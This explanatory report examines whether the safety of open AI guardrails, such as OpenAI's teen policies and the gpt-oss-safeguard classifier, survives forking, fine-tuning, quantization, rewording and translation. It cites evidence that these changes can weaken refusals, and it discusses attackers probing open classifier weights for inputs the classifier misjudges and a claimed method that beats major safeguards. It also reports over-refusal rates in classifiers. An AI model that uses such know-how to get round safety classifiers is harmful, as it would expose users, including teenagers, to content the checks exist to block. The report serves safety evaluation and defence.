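# Copying and modifying open-source AI guardrails, and whether their safety survives

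## Guardrails, how they are changed, and how to test whether safety survives

A guardrail is a text, model or program that developers add to an AI system to detect or block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. A company that runs a chatbot will often use several. Some companies and non-profit groups publish their guardrails so that a small firm or a school can protect its own chatbot without building everything itself. People who download a guardrail can reword or translate its rules, train its model further on their own examples, shrink it to run on a cheaper machine, or take only some of the files. Some then publish their modified versions.

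People have good reasons to modify guardrails. What counts as safe depends on culture, region and organisation, as *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) points out, and rules for an adult audience in the United States will not suit a German primary school. But a change can also remove protection, and the person who makes it may never find out.

Much of the copying happens on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and traced family trees from the labels that uploaders attach. One tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and holds 147 models over five generations. The most downloaded model in their snapshot was a kind of guardrail, a classifier that detects explicit images. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*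 (2025), 7% of model downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice. People in the field call the original publisher "upstream" and everyone who uses or changes the work "downstream". A downstream user can be several steps away from whoever ran the original safety tests.

### Four kinds of guardrail on the path of one message

Suppose a customer types a question into a shop's chatbot. A small program first sends the question to a safety classifier, which returns a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program sends the customer a stock refusal and the chat model never receives the question. Otherwise, the program passes the question to the chat model along with the system prompt, the shop's standing instructions for every conversation. The chat model then answers or refuses, since its developer trained it to refuse certain requests. The program may also run a classifier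 on the answer before the customer sees it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) describes this sort of filtering as widespread in chat applications.

Four kinds of published guardrail lie along that path. A policy prompt is a set of written rules that the operator gives to a classifier at the moment of use. It can be one question or run to pages, and anyone who can write can change it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) uses Jev, a model that returns a probability for any judgement a developer spells out. Its question for checking answers begins "Does this text provide harmful, dangerous, illegal, or unethical assistance" and ends with a note that a refusal does not count as harmful.

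The safety classifier, or guard model, does the labelling. Some classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are trained on a list of harm categories, while others, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, apply whatever policy the operator supplies. Both have open weights, meaning that their publishers have released the models' learned numbers for anyone to download, run and change.

A filter or rule program, which is ordinary code, surrounds the models. It determines what goes to the classifier, where the threshold lies and what happens to flagged content. It may also contain word lists or, for AI agents that act on a user's behalf, a spending cap. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) gives the core rule, which is that the program delivers an output *y* if its risk score S(*y*) is at most the threshold τ, and otherwise delivers nothing.

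The remaining kind of guardrail, safety training, is inside the chat model's own weights, so there is no separate file to delete or inspect. Developers have people rate or compare the model's answers, then adjust the weights until the model tends to refuse harmful requests. The word "guardrail" doesn't always include safety training. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* contrasts the two, whereas *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) applies the word to what the training teaches the model. The wider usage makes more sense for copied models, since a downloader can alter either kind.

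### What copying and modifying do to each kind

A fork is a copy of a published resource that someone then develops separately from the original. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter and introduces small rounding errors throughout. Redistribution is publishing the copy, altered or not, often under a new name.

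| | Fork | Fine-tuning | Quantization | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy prompt | Wording can drift from the original | No weights to change, but a retrained classifier may apply the same words differently | No direct effect; a compressed classifier may apply the same words differently | Definitions, examples or the version number can drop out |
| Safety classifier | Stays as it was on the day of copying until its new owner changes it | Moves the scores, and so which items cross the threshold | Can move scores that lie near the threshold | May arrive without its policy, threshold or documentation |
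| Filter or rule program | The new owner can edit or delete any check | Code unaffected; the scores it receives may move | Code unaffected; the scores it receives may move | May be missing from the package |
| Safety training | Comes along with the weights | Can weaken refusals | Can weaken refusals, leave them alone or strengthen them | Comes along with the weights, in whatever state the last editor left them |

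Forking a guardrail does no harm at first, and it shields the new owner from unexpected changes upstream. François and colleagues count this protection among the advantages of open tools. The problem arises later, when the upstream publisher closes a gap and the fork does not receive the fix.

### Four ways to lose protection

A guardrail that starts letting harmful content through may do so for quite different reasons, and the repair depends on which.

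Changing a guardrail's text can change how it behaves. When a general language model acts as the classifier, its behaviour depends heavily on the wording of its instruction, according to Kuamr and colleagues, whose company sells guardrails. They tested a simple instruction, a detailed one and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. A translator who softens one definition has therefore edited the guardrail, just as a programmer does by editing its code.

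Changes to a model's weights can also affect its guardrails. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) collects earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data, quantization and even noise in the weights can weaken a model's refusals. But it is hard to predict whether a change will weaken or strengthen refusals. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes damage to safety as the usual result of quantization but cites work in which compression made a model refuse more often. This isn't purely an improvement, since some of the extra refusals may be of harmless requests.

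A guardrail's surroundings, such as its blocking threshold, the language of the text, or the chat model behind it, can also change while its policy and weights stay the same. Cognetti and Krishnamachari placed Jev in front of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and ran 720 prompts labeled harmful and 250 harmless prompts from a test for excessive refusal. With the blocking threshold at 0.5, the system answered 17 of the harmful prompts and turned away 27 of the harmless ones. With the threshold at 0.9 and no other check, a setting they reconstructed from the recorded scores, it answered 47 and turned away 4. Neither setting is wrong, but somebody who copies the classifier and guesses the threshold ends up with a different guardrail from the one its publisher tested. Language matters too. François and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for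 toxicity, blocks more content in German than in other languages, and most of the language-model filters they list cover only English.

Finally, someone can leave the component out. With no filter, the system in the Jev experiment answered 527 of the 720 harmful prompts (73%). "Answered" here means only that the model did not refuse. When one author checked a random 40 of these answers by hand, 34 were harmful. A person who downloads only the language model gets this unfiltered system. People who run an open model have to add their own filter, whereas most closed models that developers reach through an online interface include some built-in filter.

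### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and a worked example

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Kumar and colleagues write these as conditional probabilities, P(accept | harmful) and P(reject | safe). The miss rate is calculated only over harmful items and the false-alarm rate only over harmless ones, so neither depends on how common harmful content is. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, depends heavily on how common it is.

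A hypothetical service receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The original guardrail misses 10% of the harmful messages and falsely flags 2% of the harmless ones. A fork misses 30% of the harmful messages and also falsely flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Original | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages missed, of 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless messages flagged, of 99,000 | 1,980 | 1,980 |
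| Correct decisions, of 100,000 | 97,920 | 97,720 |
| Overall accuracy | 97.92% | 97.72% |
| All flagged messages | 2,880 | 2,680 |

Three times as much harmful content now gets through, but accuracy has dropped by only 0.2 percentage points. An operator who watches only the daily number of flags sees a 7% fall, which could be mistaken for normal daily variation. Switching the guardrail off would raise accuracy to 99%, because 99,000 of the 100,000 messages are harmless.

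Something similar happens with real models. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six small language models under different levels and methods of compression, measuring the general quality of their answers and how often they refused harmful requests. In nine of the 51 combinations tested, quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the baseline while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, Meta's open model, the quality score rose by 8 points while refusals fell sharply. One milder compression format changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in all six models. The study has a single author, covers models of at most about seven billion parameters, and uses AI judges instead of human ones. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of the answers it relabelled and overturned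 none of the nine cases. Despite the study's limits, its results are a good reason for anyone publishing a compressed model to test its refusals as well as the quality of its writing.

### What a claim of persistence has to name

A safety property persists if the modified version scores within a stated margin of the original on the same test. Both scores are necessary because a fork with a 30% miss rate is a failure if the original missed 10% but an improvement if the original missed 40%. Any claim that safety persists also has to name the test, the margin and the sample size, because changing any of them can reverse the conclusion.

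Whether a guardrail's protection appears to survive a change can depend on the test. The 720 harmful prompts in the Jev experiment came from two public collections. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, which Jev scored at 0.98 on average, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the number answered from 2 to 5, which most people would call no change. On XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, which Jev classified less confidently, the number rose from 15 to 42, or from 7.5% to 21%, so the protection did not survive there.

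A margin is the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) requires setting it before anyone sees the data. Medical trials have long done this. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The investigators decided beforehand that a difference below 8 percentage points was acceptable. They found a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.8 to +3.9, and concluded that the lighter treatment was no worse by that standard. *DETECT-3B-Omni* itself uses a margin of 2 points when comparing an AI system's accuracy between groups.

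The right margin depends on the purpose, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* recommends a smaller one where a wrong decision would have serious consequences. The margin must also be set for a particular rate. In the worked example, the fork would easily pass with a 2-point margin on overall accuracy but clearly fail with the same margin on its miss rate.

Whether a test can detect a loss of safety depends on its sample size. A common mistake is to run a small test, find no statistically significant difference and conclude that nothing has changed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) explains that a non-significant result is as compatible with too little data as with no real difference. It recommends computing a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two versions and claiming "no worse" only if the whole interval is on the acceptable side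 of the margin.

In the worked example, a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about 10 harmful ones. The original would miss about one of them and the fork about three, a gap that chance could easily produce. A useful test therefore needs many more harmful items than ordinary traffic supplies. If both versions miss 10% and each is run on its own set of *n* harmful items, the 95% confidence interval around an observed difference of zero is about ±1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / *n*). To fit inside a margin of 5 points, *n* must be roughly 280, and for 2 points it must be above 1,700. Running both versions on the same items, as Krishnamachari advises, usually lowers these figures. The items also need to be independent, since a thousand variants of ten sentences provide far less information than a thousand separate prompts.

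### Two expectations about open guardrails

People who publish guardrails, and people who worry about publishing them, start from different expectations. They could both turn out to be right.

One argument is that openness lets many people improve a safeguard. François and colleagues make this case on behalf of a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University hosted in November 2024. They argue that open weights and tools allow independent scrutiny, let people fix problems locally and bring in cultures that a single company would overlook. They compare this with computer security, quoting the United States cybersecurity agency CISA on a general consensus that open security tools help defenders more than attackers. The hosts already favoured openness, having coordinated a public letter supporting it the year before, and the argument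 rests mostly on analogy and experience, with little before-and-after measurement. If it is correct, some forks should miss less than the original on the original's own test, or work in languages the original neglected, and the original project should adopt some of those improvements.

The other expectation is that each copy may weaken the safeguard unnoticed. Records from Hugging Face offer suggestive evidence. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence differed between parent and child in 14.98% of some 320,000 pairs, with a drift towards licences that impose fewer restrictions on use. The parent's documentation was about twice as long as the child's on average, and fine-tuned models listed fewer languages than the models they came from. These findings concern licences and documentation, which don't show whether a model still refuses what its parent refused. They do show that information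 about a model is lost from one copy to the next, so a downstream user who wants to know whether the protection has been lost too will probably have to test for it.

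## OpenAI's teen safety policies and the ROOST Model Community

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI published six policy prompts to help other developers protect teenagers who use their apps, and it invited those developers to change them. Anyone who can edit a text file can modify these guardrails, and OpenAI supplied test data for checking the result. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists the areas that the policies cover:

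- graphic violent content
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

OpenAI wrote the policies for its open-weight classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, but developers can also use them with other reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Developers can use the policies to check messages as they arrive or to scan stored messages later.

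OpenAI took advice from Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, and everyone.ai, which works on AI and young people. They helped decide what the policies should cover, how to structure the prompts and which borderline cases to consider. OpenAI says that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which leads to gaps, inconsistent enforcement or filters that block too much.

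OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says that "they do not reflect the full extent of OpenAI's internal policies or safeguards". It advises developers to add other protections, such as user controls and monitoring. Even an exact copy of the policies therefore provides less protection than OpenAI gives its own products.

The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* reported that, when the policies were released, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. One of those users was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of intensive use. None of the six published policies is devoted to suicide or self-harm.

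### How gpt-oss-safeguard reaches a decision

Developers train most safety classifiers on thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe, without showing the model the written policy. If the rules change, developers have to label new examples and train the model again. gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the written policy as input each time it classifies something, so a change to the rules takes effect as soon as somebody edits the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced the model in two sizes, of about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

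Suppose a homework app wants to check its chatbot's answer to a question about a viral stunt. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how to do this.

1. The app sends the classifier two inputs. The policy goes into the system message, the usual place for a system prompt, and the chatbot's answer goes into the user message.
2. The classifier reasons about how the policy applies to the answer, including any exceptions and conflicts between rules. The developer can set the depth of this reasoning to low, medium or high.
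3. The classifier gives its decision separately from its reasoning, in the format that the policy specifies. This can be a single digit, a category label, or a label with a short explanation.
4. The app's own code reads the decision and blocks the answer, sends it to a human reviewer or lets it through.

A developer who copies the model and the policy still has to write the code for the last step.

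OpenAI developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI gave a model policies and content to label, and rewarded it when its judgements matched those of human experts. The model learned to apply written rules in general, so it can also handle a policy that OpenAI has never seen. For example, OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could write a policy for finding posts about cheating.

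### What a published policy contains

The user guide recommends that a policy have four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from acceptable content, and short examples close to the boundary. It prints the full policy on dangerous activities, which follows this pattern with some additions.

| Part of the policy | Contents |
|---|---|
| Goal | Asks the model to classify content as VALID or INVALID, and limits the subject to activities that could physically harm a teenager |
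| Definitions | Explains "dangerous activities or challenges", "facilitation", "glorification" and "realistic simulation" |
| DC0, allowed | Safety advice, refusals, media literacy, and news without details that a reader could imitate |
| DC1, promotion | Encouragement or praise without instructions |
| DC2, facilitation | Instructions, help with finding materials, and realistic simulation |
| DC3, at-home procedures | Help with risky medical, cosmetic or body-modification procedures |
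| Label format | One label for each item, with six worked examples |
| Ambiguity and escalation | Settles unclear cases and refers some subjects to other policies |

Small details in the text can change how a message is classified. A question about where to buy a common medicine is DC0, but the same question is DC2 if the person mentions wanting it for a dangerous challenge. The worked examples and the section on ambiguity both explain this rule about intent. If an editor cut them to save space, only a brief phrase in the goal would still cover it.

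The policy also depends on other policies and on the app's code. The classifier is supposed to refer content that overlaps with self-harm or criminal activity to the relevant policy, but the pack has no policy devoted to either subject, so a developer who installs only the pack's six policies has nowhere to send that content. If a translator replaces the label INVALID and the app's code still checks for the English word, the app would block nothing, even if the classifier judged every message correctly.

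The policies' length gives developers a strong reason to edit them. The user guide suggests that a policy should ideally be 400 to 600 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), although the model can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens. The policy on dangerous activities, which the guide offers as an example, has more than 800 words, so a developer who follows the guide will want to shorten it. OpenAI bases the recommended range on "early testing", for which the guide gives no figures, and encourages developers to experiment.

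A developer who wants all six protections can run each policy separately, which requires six classifications for every message, or put all six into one prompt. The single prompt takes less computation, but OpenAI found that additional policies cause "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". For long policies with several categories, it suggests compressing each one to between 300 and 600 tokens, with one or two examples each of violations and acceptable content. With or without this compression, the combined prompt differs from the policies OpenAI published.

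Most of the guide's other advice is about reducing ambiguity. Authors should avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes priority when rules conflict, and give the required output format near both the beginning and the end. They should also send ambiguous cases to a human reviewer, which the guide describes as especially helpful where regions or languages differ.

### How well the classifier works

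OpenAI compared gpt-oss-safeguard with other models on three datasets. In its internal test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it classified the text correctly under all of them. This is a strict standard, because a model that was right 90% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 59% of the time. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard did better on this test than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger OpenAI model, and better than the open models OpenAI built them from.

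The results on public data were closer. On a moderation dataset OpenAI released in 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard slightly outperformed every other model, but its lead over Safety Reasoner was not statistically significant. On ToxicChat, a collection of user questions to an open-source chatbot, Safety Reasoner and gpt-5-thinking both did marginally better. The announcement gives only these rankings, and the details are in a technical report. OpenAI ran all three tests itself, five months before it released the teen policies. The tests measure how well the model follows some written rules, but nothing specific to teenagers.

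OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that it is slow and takes a lot of compute to run on everything a large platform receives. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. A developer who copies that arrangement adds another place where harmful content can get through, because gpt-oss-safeguard never checks what the first classifier misses.

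Some outside evidence comes from *SafePro* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents carry out professional work, which included the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. The researchers gave the model a policy they had written to match their own definition of an unsafe instruction, and it recognised such instructions far better than Qwen3Guard, a classifier with fixed categories. General-purpose models prompted to act as judges were much more accurate than either, and *SafePro* concludes that current safety classifiers lack specialist knowledge. If this is right, a developer cannot fix every weakness by improving the policy, because the model may not know enough to apply it.

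### Who has adapted the policies

The number of developers who use the teen policies is hard to measure. Unlike the models that Laufer and colleagues traced, a policy prompt is only text, so developers can paste it into a private app without leaving a public record. Counting forks on GitHub, where OpenAI published the pack, would leave out those developers and include people who copied the files but never used them.

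OpenAI released the pack through the Model Community of ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit organisation that maintains free safety software. According to ROOST's *Office Hours* (2026), notes from a public meeting on 15 April, the policies are basic examples of fairly generic risks. ROOST asked people to contribute their own adapted, stripped-down, expanded or translated versions. There are no known contributions of this kind and no known published tests of an adapted version, so there is no evidence yet on whether these policies still protect teenagers after being reworded or translated.

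The closest thing to a policy derived from OpenAI's comes from one of its advisers. Mathilde Cerioli, the chief scientist of everyone.ai, said in OpenAI's announcement that her organisation had written "an initial behavioral policy focused on risks like exclusivity and overreliance", inspired by both OpenAI's work and its own research. OpenAI's policies mostly concern the content of a message, whereas a behavioural policy concerns how a chatbot acts towards a teenager over time. This matters because a chatbot could foster dependence through hundreds of messages that are each harmless. Her report *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) treats the human-like qualities of chatbots as something designers can adjust to reduce risk. The new policy seems to be a separate document, so it can't show whether OpenAI's original rules remain effective after editing.

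Developers can run a basic test of an edited prompt with OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, which includes a validation dataset for each policy. Under the pack's instructions, developers should run the matching dataset before they put an edited prompt into use. The instructions don't specify how much worse the edited version may perform than the original, so each developer has to decide.

A good score on these datasets does not guarantee that a policy will work on real messages, because ROOST's meeting notes describe the data as synthetically generated, and real teenagers may write quite differently. A developer who translates a policy for users in another language also needs test messages in that language. If a sexual-health charity decides to allow material that the original policy forbids, correct decisions under the new policy will count as errors until somebody relabels the affected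 items. A lower score can therefore mean either that the edit damaged the policy or that it worked as intended, and the developer has to read the items where the decisions and labels disagree to find out which.

### ROOST as steward

BOOM's *Google, OpenAI, and Allies Team Up to Tackle CSAM Using AI Technology* reported that Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox had launched ROOST. ROOST also names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, among its founding partners. It is a US public charity and accepts donations. Its homepage lists technology companies and philanthropic organisations such as the Knight Foundation as partners, but not how much money each provides. Some of the companies whose models ROOST promotes are also its backers, which creates a possible conflict of interest when it praises their releases.

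ROOST maintains two main pieces of software. Osprey is a rules engine, used by Bluesky, Discord and Matrix, that detects abuse as it happens. Coop is a console where human moderators review flagged material. The third part of ROOST's work, the Model Community, brings together builders and users of open safety models.

The ROOST Model Community counts a model as an open safety model if it is free to access, runs on any platform, and has been fine-tuned specifically for safety work. ROOST prefers licences that permit commercial use and don't restrict what users do with the outputs, because platforms may have to report illegal material to the authorities. A developer that wants to become a formal partner must also meet eligibility criteria. In return, ROOST promotes the developer's model, helps with its documentation and passes on feedback from users. OpenAI was the first partner.

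A policy is easier to contribute. Anyone can share one or suggest an improvement through the community's GitHub repository. ROOST's *Platforms & Communication* describes GitHub as the public record of its projects, where contributors propose changes and review each other's work. ROOST can therefore review whatever enters its own collection, but it has no comparable way to check the versions that people keep elsewhere.

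In October 2026 ROOST published a practitioner guide, *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*, with Musubi, a company whose classifier PolicyLM joined the community the same day. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) summarises the guide's advice that developers ask how accurate a model is on their own policy, what it will cost at their scale, how fast it is, and how easily they can steer it when the policy changes. The guide also explains when a small model should pass difficult cases to a larger one and how to set the thresholds. Musubi has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice to test a model on one's own policy is sound.

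PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model fast enough for live chat, reads a written policy as gpt-oss-safeguard does, but it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category and no written reasoning. A developer who moved a teen policy from gpt-oss-safeguard to PolicyLM would have to choose a blocking threshold and would no longer have explanations to inspect, even if the policy's wording stayed the same. ROOST and Musubi scheduled a workshop for 27 October at which participants could run one policy through several models and see where the models disagreed.

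### Releases that nobody can recall

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, ROOST promised users in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that it was a permanent shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". A small platform that relies on a company's online service for moderation can lose access if the company raises the price or shuts it down. With downloaded weights and an irrevocable licence, the platform can keep using the model whatever OpenAI decides.

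The claim is largely correct about existing copies. OpenAI could delete its own pages on Hugging Face and GitHub, but not the files on other people's computers. If it found a serious gap in one of the teen policies, it could publish a corrected version, but every copy of the old one would still work as before.

Whether a correction reaches a copy depends on how the copy was made. An app that fetches the policy from OpenAI's repository each time it starts would get the new text automatically, including any changes its developer didn't want. The owner of a GitHub fork can see that the original has changed and merge the update, but has to reconcile the two versions by hand if both sides have edited the same paragraph. Text pasted into an app has no connection to the original. A translated policy stays uncorrected until someone notices the correction and translates it.

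Changes to the classifier are harder to pass on. A developer who has fine-tuned or quantized gpt-oss-safeguard can't simply add OpenAI's improvements to the modified weights, and would normally have to download the new version and repeat the work. OpenAI's instructions for the teen policies include no way to notify people who have copied the policies. Most copies may stay up to date anyway, but no known survey has checked, so it is safer to assume that a fix reaches only people who look for it.

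The validation datasets could help here. If OpenAI corrected a policy and added test messages that the old version gets wrong, the owner of a heavily modified fork could run those messages through it to learn whether it has the same gap, without adopting any of the new wording. This would require OpenAI to publish a test with each correction and fork owners to check for new tests from time to time.

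### A classifier available only on approval

OpenAI chose a different kind of release for the tool it announced on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. The classifier looks for visual signs of abuse, so it can find new material that doesn't match any image already known to investigators. It is free, but organisations have to apply for access. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an approved organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. OpenAI will not give access to individual developers without training in this kind of review, according to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child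 sexual abuse material*.

Kumari reported in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that approved organisations use the classifier through OpenAI's online interface. They send images and receive risk scores, while the model stays with OpenAI. This is almost the reverse of the arrangement for the teen policies.

| | Teen policies and gpt-oss-safeguard | Abuse-image classifier |
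|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone who downloads it | Organisations that OpenAI approves |
| What users can change | The policy text and the model's weights | How they act on the scores |
| How a correction arrives | Each user has to find, install and test it | OpenAI can update the model for everyone |
| Who can end its use | Nobody, for existing copies | OpenAI |

Under the approval system, there are no copies to weaken and spread, but users depend on OpenAI for information about how well the tool works. According to Kumari, OpenAI's early internal evaluation found that the classifier reduced the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive images as OpenAI's existing system. The company also says that a flagged image is about twice as likely to show abuse, which is consistent with the 48% reduction, since 1 divided by 0.52 is roughly 1.9. UA.News describes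 the 48% as a reduction in false flags, which would be nearly the same if most flagged images were harmless.

OpenAI published a model card describing how it built and tested the classifier. ROOST calls this the first model card for a classifier of this kind and notes that OpenAI acknowledges weaker performance on images of the youngest children and on some demographic groups. OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video. In the model card, OpenAI also calls for shared, independent testing, which matters more when outsiders can't download the model and examine it.

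ROOST supports both kinds of release. Coop connects to the new classifier and provides the review and reporting functions that OpenAI requires, so a small organisation can qualify without paying for other software. The case for requiring approval is strong for material this sensitive, but much weaker for rules about dangerous stunts, because a developer whose application is rejected might run a chatbot with no teen policy.

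### A safety floor or a false sense of security

Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, said in OpenAI's announcement that the teen policies "help set a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem". He argues that many developers start from scratch, so a free set of competent rules raises the minimum, and openness lets people improve the rules over time. This argument is persuasive for developers who would otherwise have no teen policy. However, Torney advised OpenAI on the project, and his claim is a prediction about what developers will do.

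Critics of gpt-oss-safeguard had raised different concerns a few months before the teen policies existed. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, reported in Fortune that some experts feared the open classifier would give companies a false sense of security. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said that publishing it "can help attackers as well as defenders". Anyone with the classifier's weights can privately search for inputs that it misjudges, and such inputs sometimes work against closed models too.

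Two other researchers accepted the risk but thought the release worthwhile. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term harm but thought defences would become hard to get around in the long run, because many more people could examine and strengthen them. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway. He said his group had accidentally found a method that defeated the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time. He thought open classifiers were still useful against everyone less determined.

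Trager's reply suits the teen policies quite well, since many teenagers who ask about a dangerous challenge are curious and aren't planning to defeat a classifier. It is less reassuring about teenagers who keep trying. The Next Web noted that teenagers have repeatedly got past safety features by rephrasing their requests, and doubted that better prompts would be enough for chatbots that hold long, emotionally engaging conversations.

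Even without an attacker, a company could also get a false sense of security by installing a shortened teen policy and assuming that it has the protection OpenAI tested. The floor in Torney's argument holds only if edited versions stay at least as good as the original, and neither OpenAI nor ROOST requires anyone to check. They could strengthen the argument with little effort by asking contributors to publish validation results for the original and edited policies side by side.

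John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, warned that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, it would risk "institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". The freedom to rewrite the policies is the best answer to this concern, but it also means that nobody can promise a common minimum. A partial solution would be to agree on a small set of test messages that every version must classify correctly, whatever its wording or language, and to leave the rest to local judgement.

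## Rewording, translating or replacing the policy a classifier reads

No known published test has examined an edited teen safety policy, but researchers have run similar experiments on other classifiers, changing only the model's instructions. Some changes had almost no effect, while others caused a model that had flagged too much to miss nearly half of what it should have caught.

### Rewording the instructions

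*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) merges seven public collections of harmful and harmless text into one test for content moderators. Each collection supplies about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. The model being tested reads each item with a fixed instruction, answers (A) to flag it or (B) to leave it alone, and states how confident it is.

Most of the study compares different models on the same items. In a smaller experiment, Hu changed the instruction for four models on three of the collections. One version paraphrased the instruction, and another swapped the two letters, so that (B) meant "flag". Neither edit changes what counts as harmful, so the verdicts should ideally stay the same.

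All four moderators were general-purpose language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hu did not test dedicated safety classifiers in this experiment, so the results apply most directly to developers who paste a policy into an ordinary chat model. The table lists the false-alarm rate, then the miss rate, for four of the twelve combinations.

| Model and collection | Original instruction | Letters swapped | Paraphrased |
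|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 49% / 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B on Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
| OLMo-2-7B on Ethics | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% | 6% / 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on WildGuard | 12% / 27% | 6% / 33% | 13% / 30% |

XSTest mixes unsafe questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous. With the original instruction, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless questions, which made it nearly useless as a filter. Either edit improved it greatly, although neither improved the policy itself.

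Gemma-2-9B changed in the opposite direction on Ethics, a set of short descriptions of moral and immoral actions. It was somewhat overcautious at first, but after the swap it missed 46% of the immoral actions. Its accuracy fell only from about 84% to 75%, so accuracy alone would have hidden most of the damage. Ethics is an odd test for a content filter, and Hu excludes it when comparing general models with dedicated classifiers. However, the swap also raised Gemma's miss rate from 12% to 30% on WildGuard, which includes prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards.

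Hu attributes the reversals in Gemma and OLMo to a bias towards one answer position. For these two models, changing the policy's output format mattered more than rewording the instruction, although an editor tidying the format might not think of it as changing the policy.

The paraphrase changed behaviour in six of the 12 combinations, all involving Llama or OLMo, if the false-alarm and miss rates are each allowed a margin of 5 percentage points. It looks fairly safe in Hu's summary, which uses a more lenient standard and reports that the direction of error stayed the same in 11 of the 12. A model's direction of error is "over" if its false-alarm rate exceeds its miss rate and "under" if the reverse is true, so Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest could halve without changing direction.

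Still, the paraphrase never raised a miss rate by more than 4 points, and sometimes lowered it considerably. Hu tried only one paraphrase, presumably a careful one, so the experiment doesn't show how a hasty rewrite would affect miss rates.

### Translating the policy

Developers who serve teenagers in other languages will probably want to translate OpenAI's teen safety policies. The closest evidence on the possible effects of translation comes from Mozilla.ai, a company that makes open-source AI tools. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, its researchers tested guardrails for chatbots that answer asylum seekers' questions.

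General safety rules can be inadequate for these chatbots. For example, advice to contact one's home embassy sounds harmless but could expose a political refugee to arrest. The researchers therefore wrote their own policy in English and Farsi, covering matters such as accuracy, privacy and detention risks. They also prepared the same 30 questions in both languages, and a person checked the translations.

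Three language models each answered all 60 questions, producing 180 answers. Three guardrails then judged every answer twice, once under each version of the policy. Because the two versions have the same meaning, a guardrail should reach the same verdict under both. For the two guardrails that score answers on a five-point scale, the researchers counted a difference of at least 2 points as a disagreement. For GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that returned only a pass or a fail, they counted any change of verdict.

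| Guardrail | Disagreements, by model that wrote the answers | All 180 answers |
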